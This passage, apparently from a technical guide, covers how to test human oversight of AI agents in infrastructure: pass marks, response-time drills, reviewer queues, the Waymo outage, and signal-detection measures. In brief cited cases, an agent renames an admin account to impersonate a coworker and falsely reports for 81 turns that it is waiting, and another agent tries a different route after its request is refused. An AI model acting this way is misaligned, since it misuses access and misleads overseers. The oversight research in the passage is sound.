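| Frequency | Every six months and after any change to the agent | Every six months and after any change to the agent |
| Evidence kept | Set points, alarms, stop commands and times | Screen contents, decisions and times |
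| On failure | Voltage changes move to approval | The agent can only draft payments |

Refusing an action when nobody approves it in time is sensible for payments but can be the wrong default for physical equipment, as can stopping an action partway. If a water company's agent proposes starting a standby pump and nobody answers, refusing by default may let the reservoir run dry.

### What design, procedure and performance requirements prove

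Vague oversight rules often mix requirements for the equipment, for how the company organises its staff, and for what the staff achieve, though each kind needs different evidence.

| Kind | Example | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A stop function exists and halts the agent | The function works when somebody uses it | Whether anyone will notice a reason to use it |
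| Procedure | A trained engineer is on every shift | The company ran the training and filled the roster | Whether the training changed what engineers do |
| Performance | Engineers stop the agent within 10 minutes of a bad change | These engineers managed it under the test conditions | How they, or their colleagues, would cope with other faults or a worse night |

Companies can test design requirements cheaply and often. But Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, consider it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

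Procedural evidence is weaker than it looks. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone doesn't prevent the resulting errors. A recorded approval also doesn't show that the action was correct.

Only a performance requirement addresses whether oversight works. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) take this approach to AI agents in drug development. They rate the risk of each use before counting any benefit from human review, then validate the review along with the rest of the workflow. A company that assumes the review works will underestimate the risk if reviewers miss most errors.

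The main objection to performance tests is the effort they take. Langer and colleagues point out that the tests need people who know how to run them, that results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. They suggest that a company could start with a checklist and run an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. That seems reasonable for outage notices, but switching errors can kill people, so the distributor should test its engineers even when the checklist leaves no doubt.

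Evidence from ordinary operating records takes less work to gather, but it is easy to misread. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing its work. This is true only over enough decisions. If 1 in 100 of the agent's switching steps is faulty, an engineer who has approved 50 steps without a refusal has about a 60% chance of having seen no faults. After 500 steps, that chance is below 1%, and the safety manager should ask why the engineer has refused none. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high rejection rate doesn't prove good oversight either, since the engineer may be refusing sound proposals, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates.

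### How one mapping handles the AI Act's oversight duties

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification methods. It labels each method as either a control, which is a safeguard in the company's processes or documents, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls.

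Three of the seven concern informed consent, user preferences, and the option to switch AI features on or off, which matter little in a control room. A fourth checks that the company has defined and documented its oversight arrangements, so it can only assess paperwork.

The other three methods could become tests. For manual override, the assessor confirms that a person can take control at any time. An assessor could confirm this from a design document, but having an engineer take control halfway through a switching sequence would test it. For supervisory control, the assessor judges whether people can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. This is the closest to a performance requirement, but it would need a time limit and a pass mark. The last method checks for tamper-evident logs, which an assessor could test by trying to alter an entry.

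The mapping includes tests under technical robustness, such as injecting faults and simulating attacks, but it lists "human fallback", the handover to a person when the system fails, only as a control. An assessor could easily test the fallback by injecting a fault and timing how long staff take to restore service by hand.

Buscemi and colleagues don't present their mapping as exhaustive, and they regard controls and tests as complementary. Still, a company that followed the mapping literally could complete every oversight item without observing an overseer at work.

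### A trading rule that already has numbers

Financial regulation shows that a binding rule can be more precise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Its main provisions on oversight are these:

- Monitoring systems must raise real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.
- The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".
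- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and must test its continuity arrangements every year.
- After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff re-enables it.
- Every year the firm must assess and validate its systems and governance. Internal audit, if the firm has one, checks the report and senior management approves it.
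- The annual assessment must include tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

The five-second limit applies only to the alert. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible". A firm could raise an alert in three seconds and take ten minutes to act on it, and its supervisor would have to argue about whether faster action was possible. The stress test also covers the monitoring procedures, so a firm has to consider whether its staff can cope with double the volume, but the regulation sets no pass mark for those procedures. The firm also conducts the assessment itself, and the regulation doesn't require an outsider to watch.

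The distributor can still borrow a good deal from the regulation. It requires that a risk function independent of the trader also monitor trading, much like the safety manager who reviews the engineers' approvals. The distributor could also use the doubled peak, testing its engineers with 60 switching proposals in an hour if the agent's busiest hour produced 30. But twelve months would be better for a power grid than the six-month window, which is too short because a test in September would look back only to March and miss the winter storms.

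### Setting the pass mark

No agreed measure of "safe enough" exists. Baum and Laux write that there is no ground truth for it, and that the effectiveness of oversight depends on technical, individual and contextual factors together. Burugupalli and colleagues scale the amount of evidence with an agent's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the consequences for patients. That helps a company decide where to test hardest, but it doesn't produce a pass mark. In practice, a numerical pass mark can come from the physical process, past human performance or a regulator's decision.

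#### From the physical process

The physical process is the best source for time limits. If low voltage starts to damage motors after 20 minutes, a 10-minute limit leaves a margin. Another engineer can check the 20 minutes against equipment data, so the company can't simply choose a convenient figure.

Besanson ties the time limit to the "reversibility window", the period in which a company can still undo an action without compounding the cost. This suits supervision better than approval, because an approval limit should depend on how long the action can wait. In Besanson's example, the company consults its lawyers and the relevant manager before choosing a limit of 600 seconds.

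Physics can't determine how many errors an engineer may miss, however.

#### From past human performance

A company can require that the agent and its overseer together do no worse than people did before. Suppose the distributor's records show 15 wrong steps in every 10,000 that engineers planned and carried out themselves. If 1 in 100 of the agent's proposed steps is faulty, 10,000 steps contain 100 faults, and the engineers can let through at most 15 of them, a miss rate of 15%. If the share of faulty steps rises to 3 in 100, the limit falls to 5%, so the company has to recalculate it whenever the agent changes.

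The test needs enough seeded errors, which are known faults that a tester places among the agent's proposals, to support the claim. Engineers who miss 15% of errors would have about a 20% chance of catching all of 10 seeded errors. With 30 seeded errors and at most one miss allowed, their chance of passing falls just below 5%. By comparison, showing directly, at the same level of confidence, that no more than 15 steps in 10,000 go wrong would take about 2,000 consecutive steps without an error.

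This calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It also pools the engineers' results, so good performers could mask a poor one. The old error rate may itself have been unacceptable, and a regulator could reasonably refuse a standard that allows as many injuries as before.

#### By a regulator's decision

A regulator can also just pick a number, as the European Commission did with five seconds. According to the preamble to the trading regulation, alerts should come as instantaneously as technically possible, which suggests that the limit reflects what systems could do rather than how much harm a faulty algorithm can cause in that time. Every firm faces the same limit, and an inspector can check it without debating the firm's reasoning. But a single number will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others, and it may outlast the technology it was based on.

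For infrastructure, it is most defensible to base time limits on the physical process and miss rates on past performance, with the regulator setting a minimum standard for both. The regulator should also set the required level of confidence. Otherwise a company could keep the 15% limit on missed errors but test it with only five seeded errors, and engineers who miss 15% of errors would have a 44% chance of catching all five.

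### A level sheet for switching sequences

The one-page sheet below sets out the distributor's whole requirement for switching. Its figures and the ratings behind it are illustrative. Proposed steps expire after five minutes because the network may have changed since the agent worked them out. Without the limit on refusing sound steps, an engineer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The last row follows Besanson's advice that every threshold have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes.

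| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Action class | Commands to open or close a switch that the agent proposes in order to restore supply after a fault |
| Level | Approval, with a separate confirmation for each step; the evidence supports no looser level |
| Conditions | Two authorised engineers on duty and live switch positions on screen; otherwise advice |
| Responsible people | An engineer with switching authorisation approves; a safety manager from outside the shift reviews a sample of approvals every month |
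| Information shown | Network diagram, switch positions and fault readings directly from the equipment; the engineer confirms crew locations by telephone |
| Power to refuse or stop | The engineer can refuse a step or stop the sequence without permission, and continue by hand |
| Time limit | A proposed step expires after five minutes, and the gateway then sends no command |
| Pass mark for the software | No unapproved command reaches a substation; one second after a stop, the gateway sends nothing more from the sequence; the network is in the safe state that the company declared for that step |
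| Pass mark for the engineers | They approve at most 1 of 30 seeded errors and refuse at most 1 in 10 sound steps |
| Test method | Witnessed test on a simulator with an ordinary shift, at twice the proposals of the busiest hour in the past 12 months; testers also send unapproved commands to a copy of the gateway from every account the agent can use |
| Frequency | Before first use, every six months, and after any change to the agent's model, tools, instructions or screens |
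| Evidence kept | Each proposal, what the screen showed, the decision, the engineer's account, the times and the command sent, for two years |
| On failure | The agent loses write access at once, and switching stays at advice until the company passes a new witnessed test |
| Owner and version | Control-room manager; version number, approval record, effective date and list of changes |

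## Testing whether people can respond in time

The distributor's level sheet gives an engineer five minutes to decide on a switching step, and its voltage requirement allows ten minutes to undo a bad change. Software can enforce the first limit by letting the step expire. But the company has to time two engineers on a night shift to know whether they can work that fast.

The test compares the time available before an error does harm with the time a person needs to respond. Nuclear regulators have a detailed method for this comparison, and much of it applies to AI agents.

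### How nuclear plants demonstrate a manual action

US fire rules require a nuclear plant to protect the equipment it needs for a safe shutdown. One way is to separate two redundant sets of equipment with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Some older plants ask for an exemption and rely on people instead. If a fire causes a valve to close, for example, someone walks to the valve and reopens it by hand.

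Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff assess these requests with *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a non-binding 2007 guide in which "operator" means plant staff. The plant first estimates the time available, from the cue that something is wrong until the harm occurs. It then adds up the time required, including the time to find the right procedure, brief a colleague, collect tools, walk to the equipment, act, and confirm that the action worked. The time required has to be shorter than the time available.

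A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible, and that success rate is too low to depend on. Under the guide's definition, an action is reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

The plant also has to demonstrate the action in a timed trial. At least one randomly chosen crew performs it with the minimum staffing and the normal procedures. The people performing it can't be on that shift's fire brigade, because they would have to be in two places during a real fire. If the crew is too slow, the plant can change the action, add people or protect the equipment in another way. Crews repeat the more complex demonstrations periodically.

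A demonstration is easier than a real fire because nobody fills the corridor with smoke, and the crew may not meet a locked door or a stiff handwheel. The plant therefore needs spare time for the difficulties that the demonstration left out. Estimates by a panel of experts in 2004 suggested doubling the demonstrated time. The NRC later dropped the rule it had convened the panel for, and the guide presents the factor of two as an illustration that plants need not follow.

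The guide also says that its method may not work when people have at most tens of minutes for a complicated task. Small differences between crews then matter too much for a simple pass-or-fail result. Most of the distributor's time limits are in this range, so the distributor should treat a narrow pass as a warning.

The method takes some work. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment and an estimate of how quickly the smoke detectors would respond.

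### Starting the clock at the error

The NRC measures response time from when the cue appears. With an AI agent, harm can build up before then, so the company should also measure how long the cue takes to appear.

Suppose that a bad voltage setting starts to damage motors after 20 minutes, and that engineers in a drill need 6 minutes from the alarm to restore the earlier value. If the alarm sounds 3 minutes after the bad change, 17 minutes remain, nearly three times what the engineers need. But if the meters at the end of the line report only every 15 minutes, the alarm could come 15 minutes after the change, leaving the engineers 5 minutes for a 6-minute task. The distributor would then gain more from faster meters than from better training.

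For switching, which is at the approval level, the engineer has five minutes to review a proposal before it expires. Some of that time may pass before she opens it.

### Alarm limits in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have long had a related problem, which is that one person gets too many alarms. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 both use a benchmark of about one alarm every ten minutes per person in steady operation. Under ISA-18.2, an average of about two every ten minutes is the most a person can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood.

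A company can easily calculate these rates from its alarm log. Staying within them doesn't prove that anyone responds correctly, but a company whose control room exceeds them can hardly claim careful oversight.

An agent's approval requests compete with alarms for the same person's attention. Twelve requests an hour is two every ten minutes, which would reach the manageable limit even without any alarms. A company should add requests and alarms together for each person, because if it logs them separately, it could report a manageable alarm rate while its engineers are overloaded.

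A second process-industry practice limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for a human response. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk to be claimed for protection that runs through the ordinary control system. Alarms usually run through that system, so safety analysts commonly assume that the human response to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten. They allow even this reduction only if the person has enough time to respond and the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that failed.

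If the distributor followed this practice and expected ten dangerous voltage errors a year, it could count on its engineers to stop nine. To claim fewer than one unstopped error a year, it would need an independent safeguard, such as substation equipment that restores the voltage automatically.

### A queue for one overseer

A person who can review one proposal in time may still be too slow for a stream of them. Suppose an engineer takes three minutes on average to review a proposal, so she can handle 20 an hour. Suppose also that proposals arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Queueing theory then gives the exact average wait before she starts on a proposal, in hours, as the fraction of her capacity in use divided by her spare capacity in proposals per hour.

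At 12 requests an hour, her load is 12/20, or 60%, and she could handle 8 more an hour. The average wait is 0.6/8 of an hour, or 4.5 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for a storm. Its last column shows how many proposals would still lack a decision after five minutes, counting both the wait and the review.

| Requests per hour | Engineers reviewing | Load | Average wait before review | Undecided after five minutes |
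|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 60% | 4.5 minutes | 51% |
| 18 | 1 | 90% | 27 minutes | 85% |
| 24 | 1 | 120% | Grows for as long as the storm lasts | Eventually almost all |
| 24 | 2, sharing one queue | 60% | 1.7 minutes | 36% |

A 50% increase in proposals makes the wait six times as long. At 24 proposals an hour, the engineer falls behind by about four every hour, so the queue keeps growing. Adding a second engineer reduces the wait at that rate to 1.7 minutes.

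The last column also shows a mistake in the distributor's level sheet. With one engineer, about half of the proposals would expire even at 12 an hour. With no queue, 19% would still expire because some reviews take longer than five minutes. Expired proposals leave the queue, which shortens it somewhat, but the agent has to propose the steps again. The distributor has to speed up the reviews, reduce the number of proposals, or have the software recheck the network so that a proposal can safely stay open longer.

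These waits depend heavily on the assumptions. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average waits with one engineer would be half as long. But faults in a storm tend to come in clusters. If 12 proposals arrived together at the start of each hour, the load would still be 60%, but the average wait would be 16.5 minutes instead of 4.5. The 27-minute wait at 90% load is a long-run average that takes many hours to reach, so a short storm would usually end first.

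A real company should therefore replay its own records from a past storm instead of relying on the formula. It also has to measure its own review times, because it can't take them from research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and that researchers are only beginning to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

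The calculation also shows that the night shift can't pass the level sheet's test at twice the busiest hour's volume. Sixty proposals in an hour require 180 minutes of review, and two engineers have 120 minutes between them. The distributor could call in more staff, or have the gateway limit how many proposals reach the engineers and leave the remaining faults to conventional procedures.

The engineers could also appear to pass by letting most proposals expire, because the pass mark counts only wrong approvals and refusals of sound steps. The distributor should count a sound step as refused if the engineers let it expire.

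A test on a quiet day, with one engineer and 12 requests an hour, would have revealed little of this. The company has to test its staffing at crisis load, with the smallest crew it allows on a shift.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to cross. The taxi waits for an answer, just as a switching step by the distributor's agent waits for approval.

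Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests and a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

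Waymo gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline in a filing (Waymo, 2026). Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, almost an hour after that increase began and nearly six hours after the first signals failed.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, since it is almost twice the number of cars.

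For the others, someone had to come and move the car. SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals and reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Police and fire crews moved at least two cars themselves while already dealing with an emergency, which is the double duty that the NRC forbids for its fire crews.

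Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing in March 2026. At the hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Outsiders can't work out how overloaded the assistants were without knowing how many were on duty that evening and how long each request took.

A single power cut produced all the requests, so they were far from independent. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The simple queue formula doesn't account for this. A grid has similar dependencies, because the order in which engineers restore lines matters.

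Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the timeline, since it was defensible for each car to wait, but Waymo could not answer them all. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

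Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. An infrastructure company could set a similar alert well below the load at which its staff can no longer keep up with the queue. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests, but it also lets them cross more intersections without a human check. In the distributor's terms, this moves some actions from approval towards limits. An infrastructure company making a similar change should base it on evidence that the agent performs well enough without the check, not on a shortage of reviewers.

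### What review costs

Companies have a financial reason to keep review capacity low. McKinsey's mid-2026 article *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for using the AI model. These are a consulting firm's estimates for one kind of task, and they exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure. But if they are roughly right, a manager who wants to cut running costs will consider cutting reviewers first.

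Most companies that use agents still rely heavily on people. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 68% run at most ten steps before a human intervenes and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. The respondents probably over-represent the researchers' professional networks, and the data are from 2025, so the exact shares may not hold for agents today.

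Pan and colleagues also found that 66% of the systems can take minutes or longer to respond. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests overnight. People can review this work when they have time. The distributor's staff can review maintenance tickets the same way, but for switching after a fault, the distributor needs people who are free at that moment.

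Choosing a different agent can also change how much review a company needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical auditing cases. In each case, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury, then gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A review policy determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues chose the cheapest policy that met a reliability target, then checked it on separate cases.

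Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases to reach 76% reliability, while the second needed 29.6%. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a policy can pick out the wrong answers. If an agent is confident about many of its mistakes, people have to review more of its work to find them.

This difference affects an overseer more than it might seem. If each agent produces 30 items an hour and a single reviewer spends three minutes on each item the policy selects, the average wait under the earlier queue assumptions is 4.3 minutes with the first agent and 2.4 minutes with the second.

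Chatrath and colleagues assumed how well the reviewers would perform instead of measuring it, and a target of 76% is far too low for switching. The distributor's engineers review every switching step anyway, so selective review could only help with lower-stakes work such as outage notices. Still, a company choosing between two agents should compare the review time each agent needs as well as its accuracy.

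### Drills for stopping, reversing and falling back

Testing the time limits in a requirement takes three separate drills, because a company that can stop its agent may still be unable to repair the damage or run the service without it. Zhu and Cai conclude from research up to August 2026 that the evidence for recovery lags behind the evidence that agents can act. Researchers often test recovery only in environments they can reset, and a power grid can't be reset.

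| Drill | Clock starts | Times to record on the way | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | At the agent's first wrong action | First sign on the screen, engineer's first response, stop command, last command to reach the equipment | When the network is in the declared safe state |
| Reversal | When the engineer decides to undo the actions | Complete list of changes, first value restored, last value restored | When independent meters confirm the earlier state |
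| Fallback | When the agent becomes unavailable | Staff realise it, first action by hand, arrival of extra staff, peak backlog | When the backlog stops growing and the service meets its minimum standard |

#### Stopping the agent

The tester should start the fault without warning during an ordinary shift on a simulator. If the tester tells operators to stop the agent, the drill measures only how fast they can press a button and leaves out the time they take to notice a reason to press it, which is the slow part in most real cases.

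Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed agent runs from two public collections, using an AI model, Claude, to annotate each run. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its symptom appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

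These were mostly research agents that answered questions on the web, and the sample contained only failures, so the percentages don't transfer to a control room. But the pattern is useful for designing a drill. In a twelve-step switching sequence, the tester might introduce a false reading at step two that has no obvious effect until step ten, then see whether the engineer notices early, when stopping is easy, or only after several switches are in the wrong position.

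The tester should time the drill until the equipment itself is safe, so the end time should come from the substation records. The company should repeat the drill with the agent stopped at different steps of the sequence.

#### Undoing what the agent did

Software engineers often recover from a failure by restoring a program to an earlier saved state, but doing this for an agent may change very little. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a coworker a question through the company chat. It renamed the administrator account it was using to the coworker's name, sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 more turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed.

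Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again. They also cite research in which restored agents repeated actions that had already gone through, including payments.

A reversal drill should begin with a list of everything the agent changed, taken from equipment and account records rather than the agent's own report. Staff then restore each item and confirm the restoration with an independent reading. Before the drill ends, they should restart the agent in the simulator and check that it doesn't make the same changes again. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a wrong outage notice, the company can time how long it takes to send a correction to everyone who received the original.

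The distributor can also use the result to set one of its caps. Suppose that engineers need 4 minutes after the alarm to work out what went wrong and 1 minute to restore each substation. With 17 minutes between the alarm and the first damage, they can restore 13 substations in time. If the distributor allows twice the demonstrated time for both steps, they can restore only 4. The agent should not be able to change more substations than that before an engineer has checked its earlier changes, unless the distributor adds a single command that restores them all.

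#### Running without the agent

The fallback drill is the most expensive because it has to test the hard part, which is keeping the service going. Two engineers may handle the first half hour of a storm by hand and then fall further behind every hour. The distributor could run the real network without the agent on a quiet night and run a full storm shift without it on the simulator. Both drills should use the ordinary night crew and include the phone calls that engineers would have to answer.

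The drill should begin with the agent failing silently in the middle of a sequence. The engineers then have to notice that it has stopped and work out which steps it completed, without assuming that its last message is correct.

Extra staff count only if they can arrive in time. If the distributor needs four more engineers within an hour, it should call them without notice during the drill and record who comes. It should also consider whether the same event could disable the fallback. A storm that overloads the distributor's engineers may also block the roads their colleagues need. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo began returning cars to its depots at about 3 pm, two hours before the surge in requests, because its own facilities had power problems.

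The company should also time its messages to other organisations. SFCTA reports that San Francisco officials found Waymo's responses to the city's emergency services unacceptably slow, at almost an hour in one case. The distributor's drill could include a hospital running on its backup generator that needs to know when power will return. The tester would record when the engineers learned that the restoration was late and when someone told the hospital.

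## Testing whether people notice errors

An engineer who decides on every proposed switching step within five minutes can still approve faulty ones. Her response times won't show this, so the company has to know which proposals were faulty and check what she did with them.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how well people pick out a signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from background noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to human oversight. For the distributor's engineer, the signal is a fault in the agent's proposal. Refusing a faulty proposal is a hit, approving one is a miss, and refusing a sound proposal is a false alarm.

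Suppose that 1 in 200 of the agent's proposals is faulty, and that the engineer catches 80% of the faults but wrongly refuses 10% of the sound proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, she would then make roughly these decisions:

| | Engineer refuses | Engineer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 faulty proposals | 4 hits | 1 miss |
| 995 sound proposals | 100 false alarms | 895 correct approvals |

She refuses about 104 proposals, of which only 4 are faulty. Her work is still useful because it stops four out of five faults. But the other 100 or so refusals are unnecessary, and each of those keeps customers waiting for power, so she will be tempted to refuse less often.

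What she would lose by doing so depends on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell faulty proposals from sound ones, and her bias, which is how much evidence she wants before she refuses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates the two for people who work with AI recommendations, because people with equal overall performance can have different patterns of error.

The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′:

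d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For this engineer, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. If she kept the same sensitivity but cut her false alarms from 10% to 1%, the theory predicts that she would catch only 42% of the faults, even though the share of her refusals that were justified would rise to about one in six.

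The best bias toward approving or refusing depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. If a wrong step does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal, the engineer should refuse unless the readings make a fault at least five times less likely than usual. If it does only 20 times as much harm, she should approve unless the readings make a fault about ten times more likely. If managers question every refusal but never an approval, she will approve more than she should.

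An engineer may have low sensitivity because she can't see the information she needs. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer detect it and interpret it correctly. If the crew's location appears only in a system that the engineer can't open, training won't help her catch a step that endangers the crew.

### Why the rejection rate proves nothing by itself

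Suppose the distributor's log shows that engineers refused 1% of 10,000 proposals. The agent may have made 100 faulty proposals, all of which the engineers caught. The rejection rate would also be 1% if the agent had made 1,000 faulty proposals and the engineers had caught 100 and approved 900, or if it had made no errors and they had refused 100 sound proposals.

The reason is that the rejection rate combines three unknowns:

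rejection rate = fault rate × hit rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate

To interpret its rejection rate, a company needs to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. If tests show that engineers catch a tenth of faulty proposals and never reject a sound one, then a 1% rejection rate implies that 10% of the agent's proposals are faulty.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone can't show whether users read the prompts.

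A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that people in Anthropic's test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Hightower (2026), a newsletter writer, gives the same overall percentages and attributes them to a study by Anthropic. Anthropic was arguing for its decision to replace most approval prompts with the classifier, so someone else should repeat the comparison. A fair comparison also needs to include how often people and the classifier each block safe commands.

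Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

Some prompts give people too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves a command to run a set-up script also approves the code inside it, which the prompt doesn't show. The distributor's engineer would have the same problem if her screen showed only a switch number.

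A rising approval rate is hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One person in the study refused several requests, and the agent then tried another way to do the job. A company should therefore count a fault as caught only if the agent doesn't achieve the same result through a later proposal.

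### What people miss, and why

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

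Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An infrastructure company therefore won't learn much about missed errors by asking engineers how confident they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as running the supplied example again. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not.

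The distributor could make a similar mistake by counting how many diagrams an engineer opens. She may open five and never look at the switch that matters. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' gaze and heart activity, but neither reliably distinguished the defects participants caught from those they missed. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a defect they resolved and 5.8 minutes on one they didn't. But someone who finds a defect also spends time fixing it, so a minimum review time wouldn't guarantee a better review.

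A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this result is only suggestive.

The tasks were short and participants had little at stake, so the 39% result doesn't predict how control engineers would do. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

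Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports both hit and false-alarm rates. In this online study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions (hits) and 5.9% of the required actions (false alarms).

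Fatigue probably doesn't explain these misses, since eighteen prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone. Another 44 people saw only ten prompts because a model had already approved the other eight actions, and they blocked 53.9%. Reducing the number of prompts didn't improve decisions here.

However, some of the misses may have been reasonable. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many users would welcome it. A company testing its engineers should use actions that are clearly wrong, or the test will partly measure disagreement about the rules.

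Neither study tested experts at their own jobs. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

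### Seeded errors

A company can measure its engineers' hit rate by seeding errors and recording what share they catch. Airport security has long used a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial, so nobody needs to search the bag for it. European Union aviation security rules set technical requirements for these systems.

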